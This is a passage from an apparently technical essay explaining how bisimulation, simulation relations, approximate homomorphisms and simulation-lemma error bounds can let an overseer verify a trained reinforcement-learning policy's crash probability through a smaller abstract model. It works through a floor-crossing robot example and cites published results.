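We can write the same equations for groups instead of states, solve them, and give each state the value of its group. All the states in a group have the same chance of moving into F and into every other group, so these values also satisfy the original equations. Since those equations have only one solution, the values must be the true probabilities. A verifier can get an exact answer for the large system by solving the small one.

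The theorem also holds in the other direction, so if two states are not bisimilar, some PCTL formula is true in one and false in the other. For the robot that always goes, "the probability of a crash at the next step is at most 5%" is true on C and false on B. A grouping that preserves every PCTL formula therefore can't merge states that aren't bisimilar. A grouping that only has to preserve one property sometimes can. For example, if one route has a 10% chance of a crash at the first step and another has the same chance at the fifth, they are equally likely to end in a crash, but they are not bisimilar.

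Larsen and Skou proved a similar theorem for discrete systems with a limit on how many ways each state can branch. *Probabilistic Bisimulation* (Panangaden, 2016) presents a more general result, that two states are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas of a simple logic. This result also covers systems with continuous states, such as the positions and speeds of robots.

The match between bisimulation and PCTL is looser if the policy is not fixed. Formulas then cover every way of choosing actions, such as "whatever the agent does, the crash probability is at most 1%". Song, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata*, explain that bisimilar states still satisfy the same formulas, but that states satisfying the same formulas need not be bisimilar. In their example, one state offers two choices, which lead to three end states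 with probabilities (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). A second state offers both of these and also (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). No mixture of the first two choices produces the third, so bisimulation separates the states. But the third choice never changes the maximum or minimum probability of reaching any set of end states, and no PCTL formula detects it. In this setting a bisimulation may keep more states than are needed to check a property, which takes extra work but does not produce wrong answers.

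### Policies that act differently in equivalent states

Bisimulation for all actions describes the environment, so to draw conclusions about a particular network, the overseer also needs the network to act the same way in all states within a group. Drexler, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies*, call such policies uniform. They study planning problems without randomness, including one in which a robot with two grippers carries n balls from one room to another. Only the number of balls in each place matters, so 6n groups can replace more than 2^n states. They prove that a uniform policy solves the original problems if and only if it solves the grouped ones.

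A trained network that never picks up the seventh ball would not be uniform. The groups record only the number of balls, so no policy over groups can reproduce this flaw. A proof that the grouped policy delivers every ball would therefore not hold for the network.

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot that washes dishes. Changing the kitchen wallpaper doesn't affect the task, so a bisimulation can ignore it. A network that receives camera images may still react to the wallpaper, and Zhang and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often overfits to such features. If the network makes the robot go on a type B floor in bright light but stop on the same floor in dim light, the crash probability is 0.1 in bright light and 0 in dim light, even though the two states are bisimilar.

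One remedy is to include the network's action, or its action probabilities, as an extra label in the initial partition. The algorithm then separates the bright floor from the dim one, and also separates any earlier states that lead to them with different probabilities. This requires knowing what the network does in every state, including the rare ones, which testing a sample from each group would not establish.

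Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, builds the policy into the relation instead. On-policy bisimulation averages rewards and transitions over the actions that π takes:

$$R^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)R(s,a),\qquad P^{\pi}(s,g)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'\in g}T(s'\mid s,a).$$

Two states may share a group if they have the same probability of moving into each group g, averaged over the actions of the policy π. If they must also have the same safety labels, this is ordinary bisimulation on the Markov chain that π produces, so by the PCTL theorem, states in the same group satisfy the same PCTL formulas.

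Castro uses on-policy bisimulation because bisimulation for all actions is pessimistic. It separates two states if they differ under any action, even a "pathologically bad" one that no sensible agent would take. It also compares actions by name, so two equally good states can fail to match if the best action is *a* in one and *b* in the other. On-policy bisimulation ignores action names, so it can group two mirror-image corridors even though the policy turns left in one and right in the other. An overseer who wants to predict the turn needs the action as a label here too.

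Castro also mentions that pessimism suits applications that must guarantee safe behavior. For example, suppose a cautious network goes on floors A and C but stops on B, so it never crashes. With the "unsafe" label alone, on-policy bisimulation groups all three floors with the goal and stopped states, and correctly gives a crash probability of 0. If a remote operator then orders the robot to go on B, the crash probability is 0.1, but the on-policy model doesn't contain the information needed to compute it. Bisimulation for all actions keeps B separate because going on B can cause a crash.

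### One-way simulation

For a safety proof, it is enough that the surrogate permits everything the original can do, even if the two don't behave identically. Computer scientists call this one-way relation simulation and say that the surrogate simulates the original.

Drexler and colleagues describe a construction for systems without probabilities. The states can be grouped in any way, and an arrow connects one group to another if at least one member of the first can move to a member of the second. Every path in the original system therefore has a counterpart among the groups. If states in the same group also have the same labels, and no path through the groups reaches an unsafe group, the original system can't reach an unsafe state.

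An unsafe path in the model doesn't prove that the original system is unsafe, because grouping states can join arrows into paths that the original lacks. Suppose a robot can move from cell 1 to cell 2, where it must stop, while cell 3 has a drop beside it. If cells 2 and 3 share a group, the model contains a path from cell 1 over the edge, although the robot can't get from cell 1 to cell 3. Splitting the group spares the overseer this false alarm but makes the model larger.

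When transitions are probabilistic, the surrogate can store a range of probabilities for each one. If A, B and C share a group, going crashes with a probability between 0 and 0.1. This range is enough to prove a 15% limit for every mix of the three floors, including mixes the robot has never met, but not a 5% limit. The alarm raised by the 5% check is correct if the floors are all B and false if they are all C, and we can't tell which from the merged model.

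Huth, Piterman and Wagner develop this idea for PCTL in *Three-Valued Abstractions of Markov Chains*, using models in which a formula can be true, false or undetermined. They show that some Markov chains satisfy formulas that none of their finite abstractions of this kind can prove. Refining the groups therefore doesn't always turn an alarm into a proof.

An overseer can apply the same principle to a surrogate policy by letting each group of states list several actions. For the network that goes on A and B but stops on C, a group containing B and C would list both "go" and "stop". A proof that covers every listed action covers the network, provided that each group's list includes every action the network takes in that group's states. High fidelity doesn't guarantee that the lists are complete. Farooq and Iqbal's decision trees disagreed with the drones' networks in 2.1% of the test states,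 where the networks took actions that the trees did not allow.

The direction of the relation is easy to get wrong because planners often need the opposite one. *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) requires that whenever a move between groups is likely in the small model, some behavior in the original can bring it about. An agent can then carry out plans made in the small model with close to the predicted reward. But the original may also have behaviors that the small model leaves out. For example, a model containing only the safe route through a building could meet this requirement while omitting every route that ends in a crash.

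### Changes in frequencies, dynamics and domain

The definition of bisimulation contains transition probabilities, rewards and labels, but no visitation distribution. If ι(g) is the share of runs that start in group g, the overall crash probability is

$$\Pr(\text{crash})=\sum_g \iota(g)\,x_g,$$

where the values x don't depend on ι. For the robot that always goes, the label-only grouping has x = 0.1 for B and 0 for the group that contains A and C. If half the floors are of type B, the formula gives 0.05, and if all of them are, it gives 0.1. Both figures are exact. The π* and Q* groupings failed in the same buildings because they had averaged B with other floors, using the training frequencies as weights.

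Frequencies can also shift because a different policy is acting. Bisimulation for all actions remains valid, but the overseer has to check that the new policy also acts the same way within each group. On-policy bisimulation depends on the old policy, so training the network further can invalidate it.

A change in dynamics can make a group's crash probability wrong, or it can make the grouping itself wrong. If a spill raises the crash probability on B from 0.1 to 0.3, the label-only groups are still correct, and the overseer only has to update one number. If the spill is on C and raises its crash probability from 0 to 0.2, A and C no longer belong in the same group, and the overseer has to recompute the groups.

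A change in what an agent observes can look like a change in dynamics. Zhang and colleagues study families of environments that share hidden states, transitions and rewards but differ in observations, as when someone moves a sensor or dims the lights. If each observation reveals the hidden state, the map from observations to hidden states is a bisimulation in every environment of the family. They also show which variables such a map must keep when the environments differ in single variables. In CartPole, a standard test in which a moving cart balances a pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the current reward. Predicting the return also requires both velocities, because they affect later positions and angles. By the same reasoning, a map for safety must keep every variable that can eventually influence an unsafe label.

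The relation also has a domain, the set of states for which someone has checked it. Drexler and colleagues define theirs on the states that a run can reach from a problem's initial state. Suppose the surrogate sorts floors by hardness and the robot meets ice, which nobody included in the model. The surrogate will assign the ice to some group, perhaps the one for A, and predict a crash probability of 0. The proof does not support that prediction. A floor that occurs once in a million runs doesn't cause this problem if the model included it from the start.

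All of this assumes the transition probabilities are known. Castro points out that probabilities estimated from data will almost never match exactly, so truly equivalent states will usually fail the test. Estimates can also make different states look equivalent, which is more dangerous. In 1,000 training episodes, the robot goes on floor B about ten times, and the chance that none of them ends in a crash is 0.9^10, or about 35%. An overseer who took the observed frequencies as exact would then find B and C equally safe and merge them, even with the label in place.

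### Which relation answers which question

The right relation for an override depends on how the supervisor intervenes. If the supervisor changes one action and the network then resumes, the states need to match for every action only on that first step, and on-policy bisimulation is enough afterwards. Dean and Givan use a similar construction to find improvements to a policy. They add a variable that is true only on the first step, allow any action on that step, and follow the old policy afterwards.

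Preserving safety under repeated overrides requires a stronger equivalence. *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, Panangaden and Precup, 2009) compares bisimulation with trace equivalence, under which two states give the same probabilities of observations for every sequence of actions. Trace equivalence is not sufficient if a supervisor can choose actions based on the state the robot has reached. Suppose one corridor leads to a junction where turning left and turning right each crash with probability 0.5. Another leads, with equal probability, to a junction where only left crashes or to one where only right does. If the only observation is whether the robot has crashed, any fixed sequence of turns has the same crash probability from both corridors, so they are trace equivalent. Bisimulation distinguishes them because they lead to junctions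 with different crash probabilities for each turn. This difference matters for safety because a supervisor who can see which junction the robot has reached can prevent every crash in the second corridor but not in the first.

The table gives the weakest of these relations that answers each question. "What follows" covers everything that PCTL can express about the chosen labels.

| Oversight question | Weakest relation | What the answer depends on |
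|---|---|---|
| Which action does the network take in this state? | same action of the network | the network |
| Is the risk below a given limit if the network runs undisturbed? | one-way simulation that respects safety labels; alarms may be false | the network and the dynamics |
| What follows if the network runs undisturbed? | on-policy bisimulation with safety labels | the network and the dynamics |
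| What follows if someone overrides the next action and the network then resumes? | same labels and, for every action, the same chance of moving to each on-policy group | the network and the dynamics |
| What follows if a supervisor who sees the state can override at any time? | bisimulation for all actions, with safety labels and the network's action as an extra label | the network and the dynamics |
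| What follows under new dynamics? | the relation from the matching row above, checked again with the new transitions | the network and the new dynamics |

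## How much can go wrong when an abstraction is only approximate?

Exact bisimulation rarely holds in real data. If the robot crashed on floor A once in 10,000 attempts instead of never, an exact method would have to separate floor A from floor C. Most overseers would merge the two anyway, and would then want to know how wrong the small model's predictions can be.

How much can go wrong depends mostly on how long a run lasts. A model that misplaces 1% of the probability at each step is nearly right about any single step, but after a hundred steps its predicted runs may differ considerably from the real ones. Error bounds therefore tend to multiply the one-step mismatch by 1/(1 − γ), the effective number of steps under a discount factor γ, which is 100 when γ = 0.99. Some bounds multiply by this factor two or three times.

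### Matching actions as well as states

Bisimulation matches actions by name, so it can separate states that differ only in orientation. *Approximate Homomorphisms* (Ravindran and Barto, 2004) gives the example of a grid that is symmetric about the diagonal running up to the goal in the top right corner. Cells A and B are mirror images. Moving east from A and moving north from B both bring the agent one step closer to the goal and lead to mirror-image cells. But moving east has different effects from A and from B, so the two cells are not bisimilar.

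An MDP homomorphism handles this with two maps. The first is a state abstraction φ, as before. The second, m_s, translates each action available in state s into an action of the small model, and the translation can differ from state to state. The small model's rewards R′ and transitions T′ must satisfy, for every s, a and group g,

$$R'(\phi(s),m_s(a))=R(s,a),\qquad T'(g\mid \phi(s),m_s(a))=\sum_{s'\in g}T(s'\mid s,a).$$

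In the grid, φ sends A and B to the same group, and the action maps send "east from A" and "north from B" to the same abstract move. If the action maps leave all action names unchanged, the definition reduces to bisimulation.

To use a policy from the small model, the agent looks up the abstract action for φ(s) and translates it back into an action for s. Ravindran and Barto call this lifting and showed that lifting an optimal policy gives an optimal policy in the original MDP.

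As with bisimulation, conclusions about a trained network hold only if the network also acts alike in merged states and those states have matching safety labels. Here, the actions must be translated before they are compared.

### Approximate homomorphisms and their loss bound

Now suppose moves east succeed with probability 0.9 and moves north with probability 0.8, and a failed move leaves the agent where it was, so the symmetry is no longer exact. An approximate homomorphism keeps the two maps and gives the small model a weighted average of the rewards and transitions of the state-action pairs it merges. With equal weights, the merged move succeeds with probability 0.85.

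Ravindran and Barto recommend equal weights when nothing else is known. If the weights instead come from an agent's visit frequencies, the size of the error changes with the agent's behavior.

This definition is very permissive. Ravindran and Barto point out that it allows a map from any MDP to any other, so everything depends on the size of the mismatch, which they measure with three quantities. K_r is the largest difference between a pair's true reward and the reward in the small model. K_p is the largest sum, over all groups, of the differences between a pair's true transition probabilities and the model's. δ is the range of rewards in the small model. If an agent plans optimally in the small model and lifts the resulting policy, its loss of value from any starting state is at most

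$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(K_r+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\delta\,\frac{K_p}{2}\right).$$

To check this on the grid, suppose there are no obstacles, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ = 0.9. The last move into the goal has an expected reward of 0.9 or 0.8, compared with 0.85 in the model, so K_r = 0.05. The transition mismatch is |0.9 − 0.85| + |0.1 − 0.15|, so K_p = 0.1. With δ = 0.85, the bound is 8.65.

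No policy on this grid can earn more than 1, so the bound rules nothing out. The true loss is zero. Every shortest route from a given cell has the same number of moves east and the same number north, so all shortest routes are optimal. Ravindran and Barto anticipate such cases, noting that the best action depends only on which action has the highest value, and that errors often don't change the ranking. They also warn that the loss can be unbounded without discounting (γ = 1).

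### Distances between states

K_p treats all misplaced probability alike. So does the total variation distance, which is half the same kind of sum:

$$TV(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_{s}|P(s)-Q(s)|.$$

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of outcomes. Suppose a sliding robot always stops in cell 5 under P and in cell 6 under Q. The distance is then 1, the maximum, even if the two cells are equally safe and equally far from the goal.

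The Wasserstein distance, also called the Kantorovich metric, takes account of how different the outcomes are. It is the lowest cost of rearranging P into Q when moving one unit of probability from s to s′ costs d(s, s′):

$$W_d(P,Q)=\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\sum_{s,s'}\lambda(s,s')\,d(s,s'),\qquad \sum_{s'}\lambda(s,s')=P(s),\quad \sum_{s}\lambda(s,s')=Q(s').$$

If cells 5 and 6 are only 0.01 apart, the distance between the two predictions is 0.01.

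Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, used this to turn bisimulation from a yes-or-no relation into a distance. For rewards between 0 and 1, one version of their bisimulation metric is

$$d(s,s')=\max_a\Bigl\{(1-\gamma)\,|R(s,a)-R(s',a)|+\gamma\,W_d\bigl(T(\cdot\mid s,a),T(\cdot\mid s',a)\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

The distance d appears on both sides of the equation because how close two states are depends on how close their successors are. We can solve for d by starting with all distances at 0, computing the right-hand side, and feeding the result back in repeatedly. The first round captures differences in immediate reward, the second adds differences one step later, and so on. The distances never decrease, and they converge to the smallest solution of the equation, called its least fixed point. After n rounds, each distance is within γ^n of its final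 value.

Two states have distance 0 exactly when they are bisimilar, and the metric d bounds the difference between their optimal values: (1 − γ)|V*(s) − V*(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′). A small change in the transition probabilities changes d only slightly, but it can stop two states from being exactly bisimilar.

Ferns and colleagues tested the metric on a 5 × 5 grid, merging states within a chosen tolerance of each other. The error bound tracked the true error but became looser as γ increased to 0.9. A variant based on total variation was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute, but at high γ it jumped from merging nothing to merging everything as the tolerance grew. The Wasserstein version's computation time grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of states, which makes it impractical for many of the systems that are too large to verify directly.

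Like bisimulation, this metric compares actions by name. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden (2008) removed that restriction in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*. For each action in one state, their metric finds the most similar action in the other state. It takes the largest distance among these matches, repeats the comparison in the opposite direction, and keeps the larger result. Two states have distance 0 exactly when some homomorphism merges them. The new distance is never larger than the old one and still limits the difference in optimal value, so its bound is at least as tight.

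Taylor and colleagues' test environment was a cross with a reward at the center and four arms of six cells each, where moves succeed 80% of the time. As the tolerance grew, the number of groups fell quickly to six or seven. Seven is the natural number, with one group for the center and one for each distance from it. The older metric tended to merge neighboring cells first, although neighbors can behave quite differently. Taylor and colleagues also recovered Ravindran and Barto's bound from their own by replacing the Wasserstein distance with a cruder estimate based on total variation.

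### Approximate versions of the hierarchy's levels

One can also relax the conditions in Li and colleagues' hierarchy directly, by requiring quantities to be within ε of each other instead of equal. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, did this for Q*-irrelevance and model-irrelevance. They added two conditions on an action's value relative to those of the other actions in the same state, one using the Boltzmann share e^Q/Σe^Q and the other the plain share Q/ΣQ.

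Each bound below limits the loss from planning in the small model and acting in the original, assuming rewards between 0 and 1. There are n states and m actions, and the denominators of the shares may vary by at most kε within a group. A bound is informative only if it is below 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible value. The last column gives the ε at which each bound reaches this value in an MDP with 100 states, 3 actions and γ = 0.95, in the most favorable case, k = 0.

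| What is within ε in a group | Bound on the loss | Bound is uninformative from |
|---|---|---|
| optimal action values | $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ | ε = 0.025 |
| rewards and transitions | $2\varepsilon\,(1+\gamma(n-1))/(1-\gamma)^3$ | ε ≈ 0.000013 |
| Boltzmann shares | $2\varepsilon\,\bigl(\tfrac{m}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon k+k\bigr)/(1-\gamma)^2$ | ε ≈ 0.0004 |
| plain shares | $2\varepsilon\,\bigl(\tfrac{m}{1-\gamma}+k\bigr)/(1-\gamma)^2$ | ε ≈ 0.0004 |

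Model-irrelevance is the finest level of the exact hierarchy, yet its approximate version has the weakest guarantee. An error of ε in a transition probability can recur at every step, whereas an error of ε in an optimal value already includes all future consequences. The condition also allows an error of ε for each target group, and with 100 groups these errors can add up. Limiting the total variation distance instead would remove the factor n.

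The paper gives no bound for a*- or π*-irrelevance. For π*-irrelevance, no bound of this form could shrink to zero with ε, because planning can fail even when the condition holds exactly.

In experiments at γ = 0.95, Abel and colleagues grouped states with approximately equal optimal values. In a taxi task, the agent's performance did not drop until the tolerance ε reached about 0.025, and then it collapsed. They attribute the collapse to the task having a goal, since the agent can't finish and gets no reward once a grouping merges states that differ in a crucial fact. In a random MDP with many near-optimal policies, performance declined smoothly. The fact that a tolerance was harmless in one task is therefore weak evidence that it will be harmless in another.

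Minefield, another test environment used by Abel and colleagues, shows that any bound on lost value limits harm only as far as the reward penalizes it. Ordinary moves earn 0.2, moving up in the top row earns 1, and stepping on a mine earns 0, so the agent loses only 0.2 by stepping on a mine instead of making an ordinary move. At the tolerance of 0.5 they list for this environment, two states can share a group even if moving up leads onto a mine from one and onto clear ground from the other. They report that performance stayed very close to optimal, but an agent could perform that well and still step on a few extra mines.

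A bound on value counts each event only by its effect on the reward. If the designer gave a harm a small penalty, many such harms can occur within the bound. If the designer left the harm out of the reward, any amount of it can occur even when the loss is zero. For example, the robot's reward-only model merged a crash that was certain to happen with a safe arrival.

### A bound on the probability of harm

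An overseer can avoid this problem by bounding the reachability probability directly. Let π be the network's policy, which is held fixed, and let F be the set of unsafe states. The discounted reachability probability x_s is the expected value of γ^τ, where τ is the step at which a run from state s first enters F. Runs that never enter F count as 0. Let x̂ be the same quantity in the small model.

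Suppose that φ never merges safe and unsafe states. Suppose also that, for every original state s, the total variation distance between the network's true probabilities of moving to each group and the model's probabilities for φ(s) is at most ε. Outside F, the two quantities satisfy

$$x_s=\gamma\sum_{s'}P^{\pi}(s,s')\,x_{s'},\qquad \hat x_{\phi(s)}=\gamma\sum_g\hat P(\phi(s),g)\,\hat x_g.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

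$$x_s-\hat x_{\phi(s)}=\gamma\sum_{s'}P^{\pi}(s,s')\bigl[x_{s'}-\hat x_{\phi(s')}\bigr]+\gamma\sum_g\bigl[P^{\pi}(s,g)-\hat P(\phi(s),g)\bigr]\hat x_g.$$

Call the largest gap in any state Δ. The first sum is an average of gaps, so it contributes at most γΔ. In the second, every x̂ lies between 0 and 1, and shifting a share ε of the probability among such numbers changes their average by at most ε. Hence Δ ≤ γΔ + γε, and

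$$\Delta\le\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Without discounting, each step adds at most ε of error, so the total error over H steps is at most Hε. This argument is a version of the simulation lemma, a standard bound on the error in value from evaluating a policy in an imperfect model.

At γ = 0.99, a one-step error of 0.01 allows an error of 0.99 in the reachability probability, which is nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. Guaranteeing an error below 0.001 in that probability requires a one-step error ε of about 0.00001. Estimating the 10% crash probability on floor B to within 0.00001, with 95% confidence, would take about 3.5 billion visits to the floor, or 350 billion episodes, because the robot meets floor B once in a hundred episodes.

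Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that the usual argument overcounts. It charges the model for a fresh error at every step, including steps after the true run and the modeled run have already separated. They show instead that after t steps the two distributions over states still overlap by at least (1 − ε)^t. Applied to reachability, the same reasoning gives

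$$\Delta\le\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}\quad\text{with discounting},\qquad \Delta\le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^H\quad\text{over } H \text{ steps}.$$

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the new bound on the error is 0.50, compared with 0.99 for the old one. Over 200 undiscounted steps with the same ε, the bound falls from 2, which is larger than the error can be, to 0.87. When ε is very small, the two bounds are nearly equal, so the required ε is still about 0.00001.

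No tighter bound is possible from ε alone. In an example adapted from Lobel and Parr, a robot never crashes, but a model gives it a crash probability of ε at every step, and the model's error equals the bound. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from the tightness result that improvements have to come from how people train a model rather than from sharper analysis of the same gap.

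The condition on ε is also strict because it covers the surrogate's choice of action. If a deterministic surrogate picks the wrong action in even one state, and the right and wrong actions lead to different groups, then ε is 1. So ε can still be 1 when fidelity is 97.9%, as it is for Farooq and Iqbal's trees.

### What a worst-case bound covers

This condition is strict, but it makes the guarantee independent of how often each state occurs. Since no state has a gap above Δ, the average gap can't exceed Δ for any mixture of starting states. The bound therefore still holds if a rare state becomes common after deployment.

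The model that merges the robot's three floors assigns a crash probability of 0.001, but the true probability on B is 0.1, so ε = 0.099. The overseer can conclude that the crash probability is at most 0.001 + 0.099 = 0.1 in any building made of these floors, and a building with only B floors reaches that limit.

New dynamics can weaken the bound, but only by a predictable amount. If the new transition probabilities are within a total variation distance η of the old ones in every state, the model's error is at most ε + η per step. For example, if a spill raises the crash probability on B from 0.1 to 0.3, then η = 0.2.

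The same strictness explains why worst-case bounds are usually loose. Suppose the robot crosses 100 floors per run. It crashes in about 9.5% of runs in a building with the training mix, but in 99.997% of runs in a building made only of B. A guarantee that covers both buildings has to allow for the higher crash rate, so it is nearly useless to an overseer who knows the robot will stay in the first building.

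Some of the looseness is avoidable, because total variation counts every misplaced unit of probability as though it could turn a safe run into a crash. If the model predicts the wrong one of two equally dangerous hallways, ε can be as high as 1 even though the predicted crash probability is exactly right.

A Wasserstein distance based on danger would not count the confusion. We can build one by setting the distance between two states to 1 if only one of them is unsafe, and otherwise to γ times the Wasserstein distance between their next-state distributions under π. The induction that Ferns and colleagues used for values also shows that this distance is at least the difference in discounted reachability. The two hallways are at distance 0. For a robot that always goes, floors B and C are at distance 0.099 when γ = 0.99, exactly the difference between their discounted crash probabilities. But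 computing this distance requires knowing the transitions in every state, including the rare ones.

### Transition probabilities as intervals

A single ε applies the worst error to every group of states, although most groups may be nearly uniform. An interval model stores a range for each transition probability, as in one-way simulation, so only groups whose states differ substantially get wide ranges. Dean, Givan and Leach proposed such models, called bounded-parameter MDPs, in 1997 for groups of states that are similar but not identical.

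To find the highest possible risk, a verifier uses the most dangerous probabilities that the intervals allow. Suppose a group can lead to a crash with probability between 0 and 0.1, to a hallway with probability between 0.2 and 0.5, and to the goal with probability between 0.5 and 0.7, and that a robot in the hallway later crashes with probability 0.3. The lower limits add up to 0.7. The verifier assigns the remaining 0.3 to the most dangerous outcomes first, with 0.1 going to the crash and 0.2 to the hallway, so the highest risk is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.22. To find the lowest risk, it assigns 0.2 to the goal and 0.1 to the hallway, which gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Over longer runs, the hallway's risk is itself a range, and the verifier repeats the calculation until the limits converge.

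*An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Ravindran, 2004) uses optimistic and pessimistic choices of this kind for a navigation task. Ravindran and Barto still prefer weighted averages for estimating lost reward, because interval models give very loose bounds. An interval model describes a whole family of MDPs, most of which correspond to no real situation.

That objection matters less in a safety check, because the overseer wants an upper limit that holds for whichever member of the family is real. The pessimistic calculation provides one as long as the intervals contain the true probabilities. Intervals estimated only from common states don't meet that condition. If the robot's records for the merged floors included no visits to B, the estimated upper limit on the probability of a crash could be close to 0.

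### Carrying a policy into another environment

Comparing a small model with its original is a special case of comparing two MDPs, so the same tools apply when an agent takes a policy from a simulator into the world. In *Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs*, Castro and Precup (2010) solve a small task and use bisimulation distances to decide which of its actions to copy in each state of a larger task.

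Their guarantee concerns one copied action. Let D be the distance between a source state s and a target state t, measured in units of value, so that it limits the difference between the values of the same action in the two states. If action a is optimal in s, then

$$V^*_{2}(t)-Q^*_{2}(t,a)\le |V^*_{2}(t)-V^*_{1}(s)|+|Q^*_{1}(s,a)-Q^*_{2}(t,a)|\le 2D,$$

where the subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the source and the target. The factor of 2 is necessary. If two actions are worth 0.5 each in the source, the agent may copy the first. In the target, the first might be worth 0.5 − D and the second 0.5 + D, so the agent loses exactly 2D.

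The limit assumes that the agent acts optimally after the copied action, but an agent that copies a policy does so at every step. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, bound the loss in that case. If D is now the largest distance between any target state and the source state it copies from, and L is the policy's loss in the source, the loss in the target is at most

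$$\frac{2D}{1-\gamma}+\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,L.$$

At γ = 0.99 the bound is 200D + 199L, so the guarantee after transfer is weak even for a slightly suboptimal policy. Tao and colleagues tested the bound on random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, running 100 trials for each γ from 0.1 to 0.9. The bound consistently held, while a distance that earlier researchers had used to predict transfer failed to bound the loss. Tao and colleagues also halved an existing bound on how much merging states changes the optimal value, from 2D/(1 − γ) to D/(1 − γ), where D is now the largest distance between a state and its group's representative.

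The most useful part of their work for oversight may be the version for a fixed policy, which need not be optimal. It bounds how much the policy's values can differ between two environments. If an unsafe label replaces the reward, the same construction bounds how much the policy's discounted crash probabilities can differ. Like on-policy bisimulation, this version is less pessimistic but doesn't cover a supervisor's overrides.

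### Preserving value with weaker conditions

Giving the small model more memory can also reduce the mismatch. Cipollone and colleagues use a model in which transitions depend on the previous group as well as the current one. In their grid example, the chance of leaving a room by a particular exit depends on where the agent came in, so knowing the previous room makes the prediction more accurate without splitting the current room into smaller groups.

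Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, instead weaken the requirement itself. Each of their abstract states is a probability distribution over original states. Collect these distributions as the rows of a matrix N, and let P^π and R^π be the transition matrix and expected rewards of the original under π. The small chain, with transition matrix P_U and rewards R_U, has to satisfy

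$$P_U N=NP^{\pi},\qquad R_U=NR^{\pi}.$$

Averaging over original states and then taking a step must give the same result as taking a step in the small chain and then averaging. Then V_U = NV^π, so the value of each abstract state is exactly the weighted average of the original values.

Zhao and colleagues prove that such a chain exists for every policy if and only if each next-state distribution in the original is a linear combination of the rows of N. This condition is weaker than requiring a homomorphism. For example, if every next-state distribution is a mixture of the same two distributions, two abstract states are enough, but a homomorphism may need three or more. When the condition fails, the error in expected return is at most the size of the one-step mismatch divided by 1 − γ.

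The robot's floors meet the condition exactly. Let one abstract state consist of 98% A, 1% B and 1% C, and give the goal, crash and stopped states one abstract state each. Every action leads to some mixture of those three, so the theorem applies. In the small chain, going has an average value of 0.998 and an average crash probability of 0.001, and both figures are exact.

The theorem also requires the distribution of starting states to be a combination of the rows of N for performance to match. A building with only B floors violates it, since no combination of the four rows puts all its weight on B. In that building, the small chain is as wrong as the π* grouping was, even though it satisfies its defining equations exactly.

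## What does a guarantee averaged over visited states say about rare ones?

A worst-case bound covers rare states, but it requires the one-step error in every state, which nobody can measure when the environment is unknown and has infinitely many states. An average over the states a policy visits is much easier to measure, because every run of the policy supplies more samples. Delgrange and colleagues built a verification method on such averages in 2021. It takes a trained network and a simulator and produces a small discrete model of the environment, along with a simpler policy that a program can verify in that model. They call the result a variational MDP. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) changed how the model learns, which made the process up to ten times faster.

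### From a trained network to a model that a program can check

The original policy first runs in the simulator, producing a record of states, actions, rewards and next states. A neural network called the encoder then serves as φ, turning each state into a string of bits. Each possible string is one abstract state, so 9 bits give 512 abstract states. The encoder outputs a number for each bit, and the bit is 1 if that number is positive.

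Some bits are reserved for labels such as "unsafe". The encoder copies a state's labels into these bits instead of learning them, so two states with different labels can never share an abstract state. This holds even in states the policy has never visited, as long as the labels are correct there. The learned bits still have to separate the robot's floors A and B, which have the same labels.

Other networks learn the small model's rewards and transition probabilities. If the original actions are continuous, such as engine thrust, the method also learns a short list of abstract actions and how to translate them back. It learns a distilled policy as well, which chooses an action from the bits alone. In the 2023 version, training minimizes the error in reconstructing the recorded transitions from the bits and the mismatch in rewards and transitions. To train the distilled policy to behave like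 the original, it also minimizes a distance between the transitions that the original policy generates and those that the distilled policy generates inside the model.

The 2021 version predicted each bit of the next state separately, which can give positive probability to combinations of labels that no state has. Suppose an abstract state leads to the goal with probability 1/2 and to each of two unsafe states with probability 1/4. The network correctly predicts 1/2 for "goal" and 1/2 for "unsafe", but because it treats the two labels as independent, it also gives probability 1/4 to a state that has both. The 2023 version avoids this by predicting each bit given the bits before it.

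The encoder can also collapse, sending almost every state to the same few strings. In one CartPole run of the 2021 version, it ended up using only two abstract states. Delgrange and colleagues countered this partly by replaying transitions from rarely used abstract states more often. The 2023 version doesn't collapse and drops this replay method. It therefore trains on each state about as often as the original policy visits it, with no extra weight on rare states.

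### Two losses and how to estimate them

Let ξ(s, a) be the long-run share of steps in which the distilled policy is in state s and takes action a, and ξ(s) the share it spends in s. Write R̂ and T̂ for the small model's rewards and transitions, and φT for the true probabilities of moving to each abstract state. The method measures a reward loss and a transition loss:

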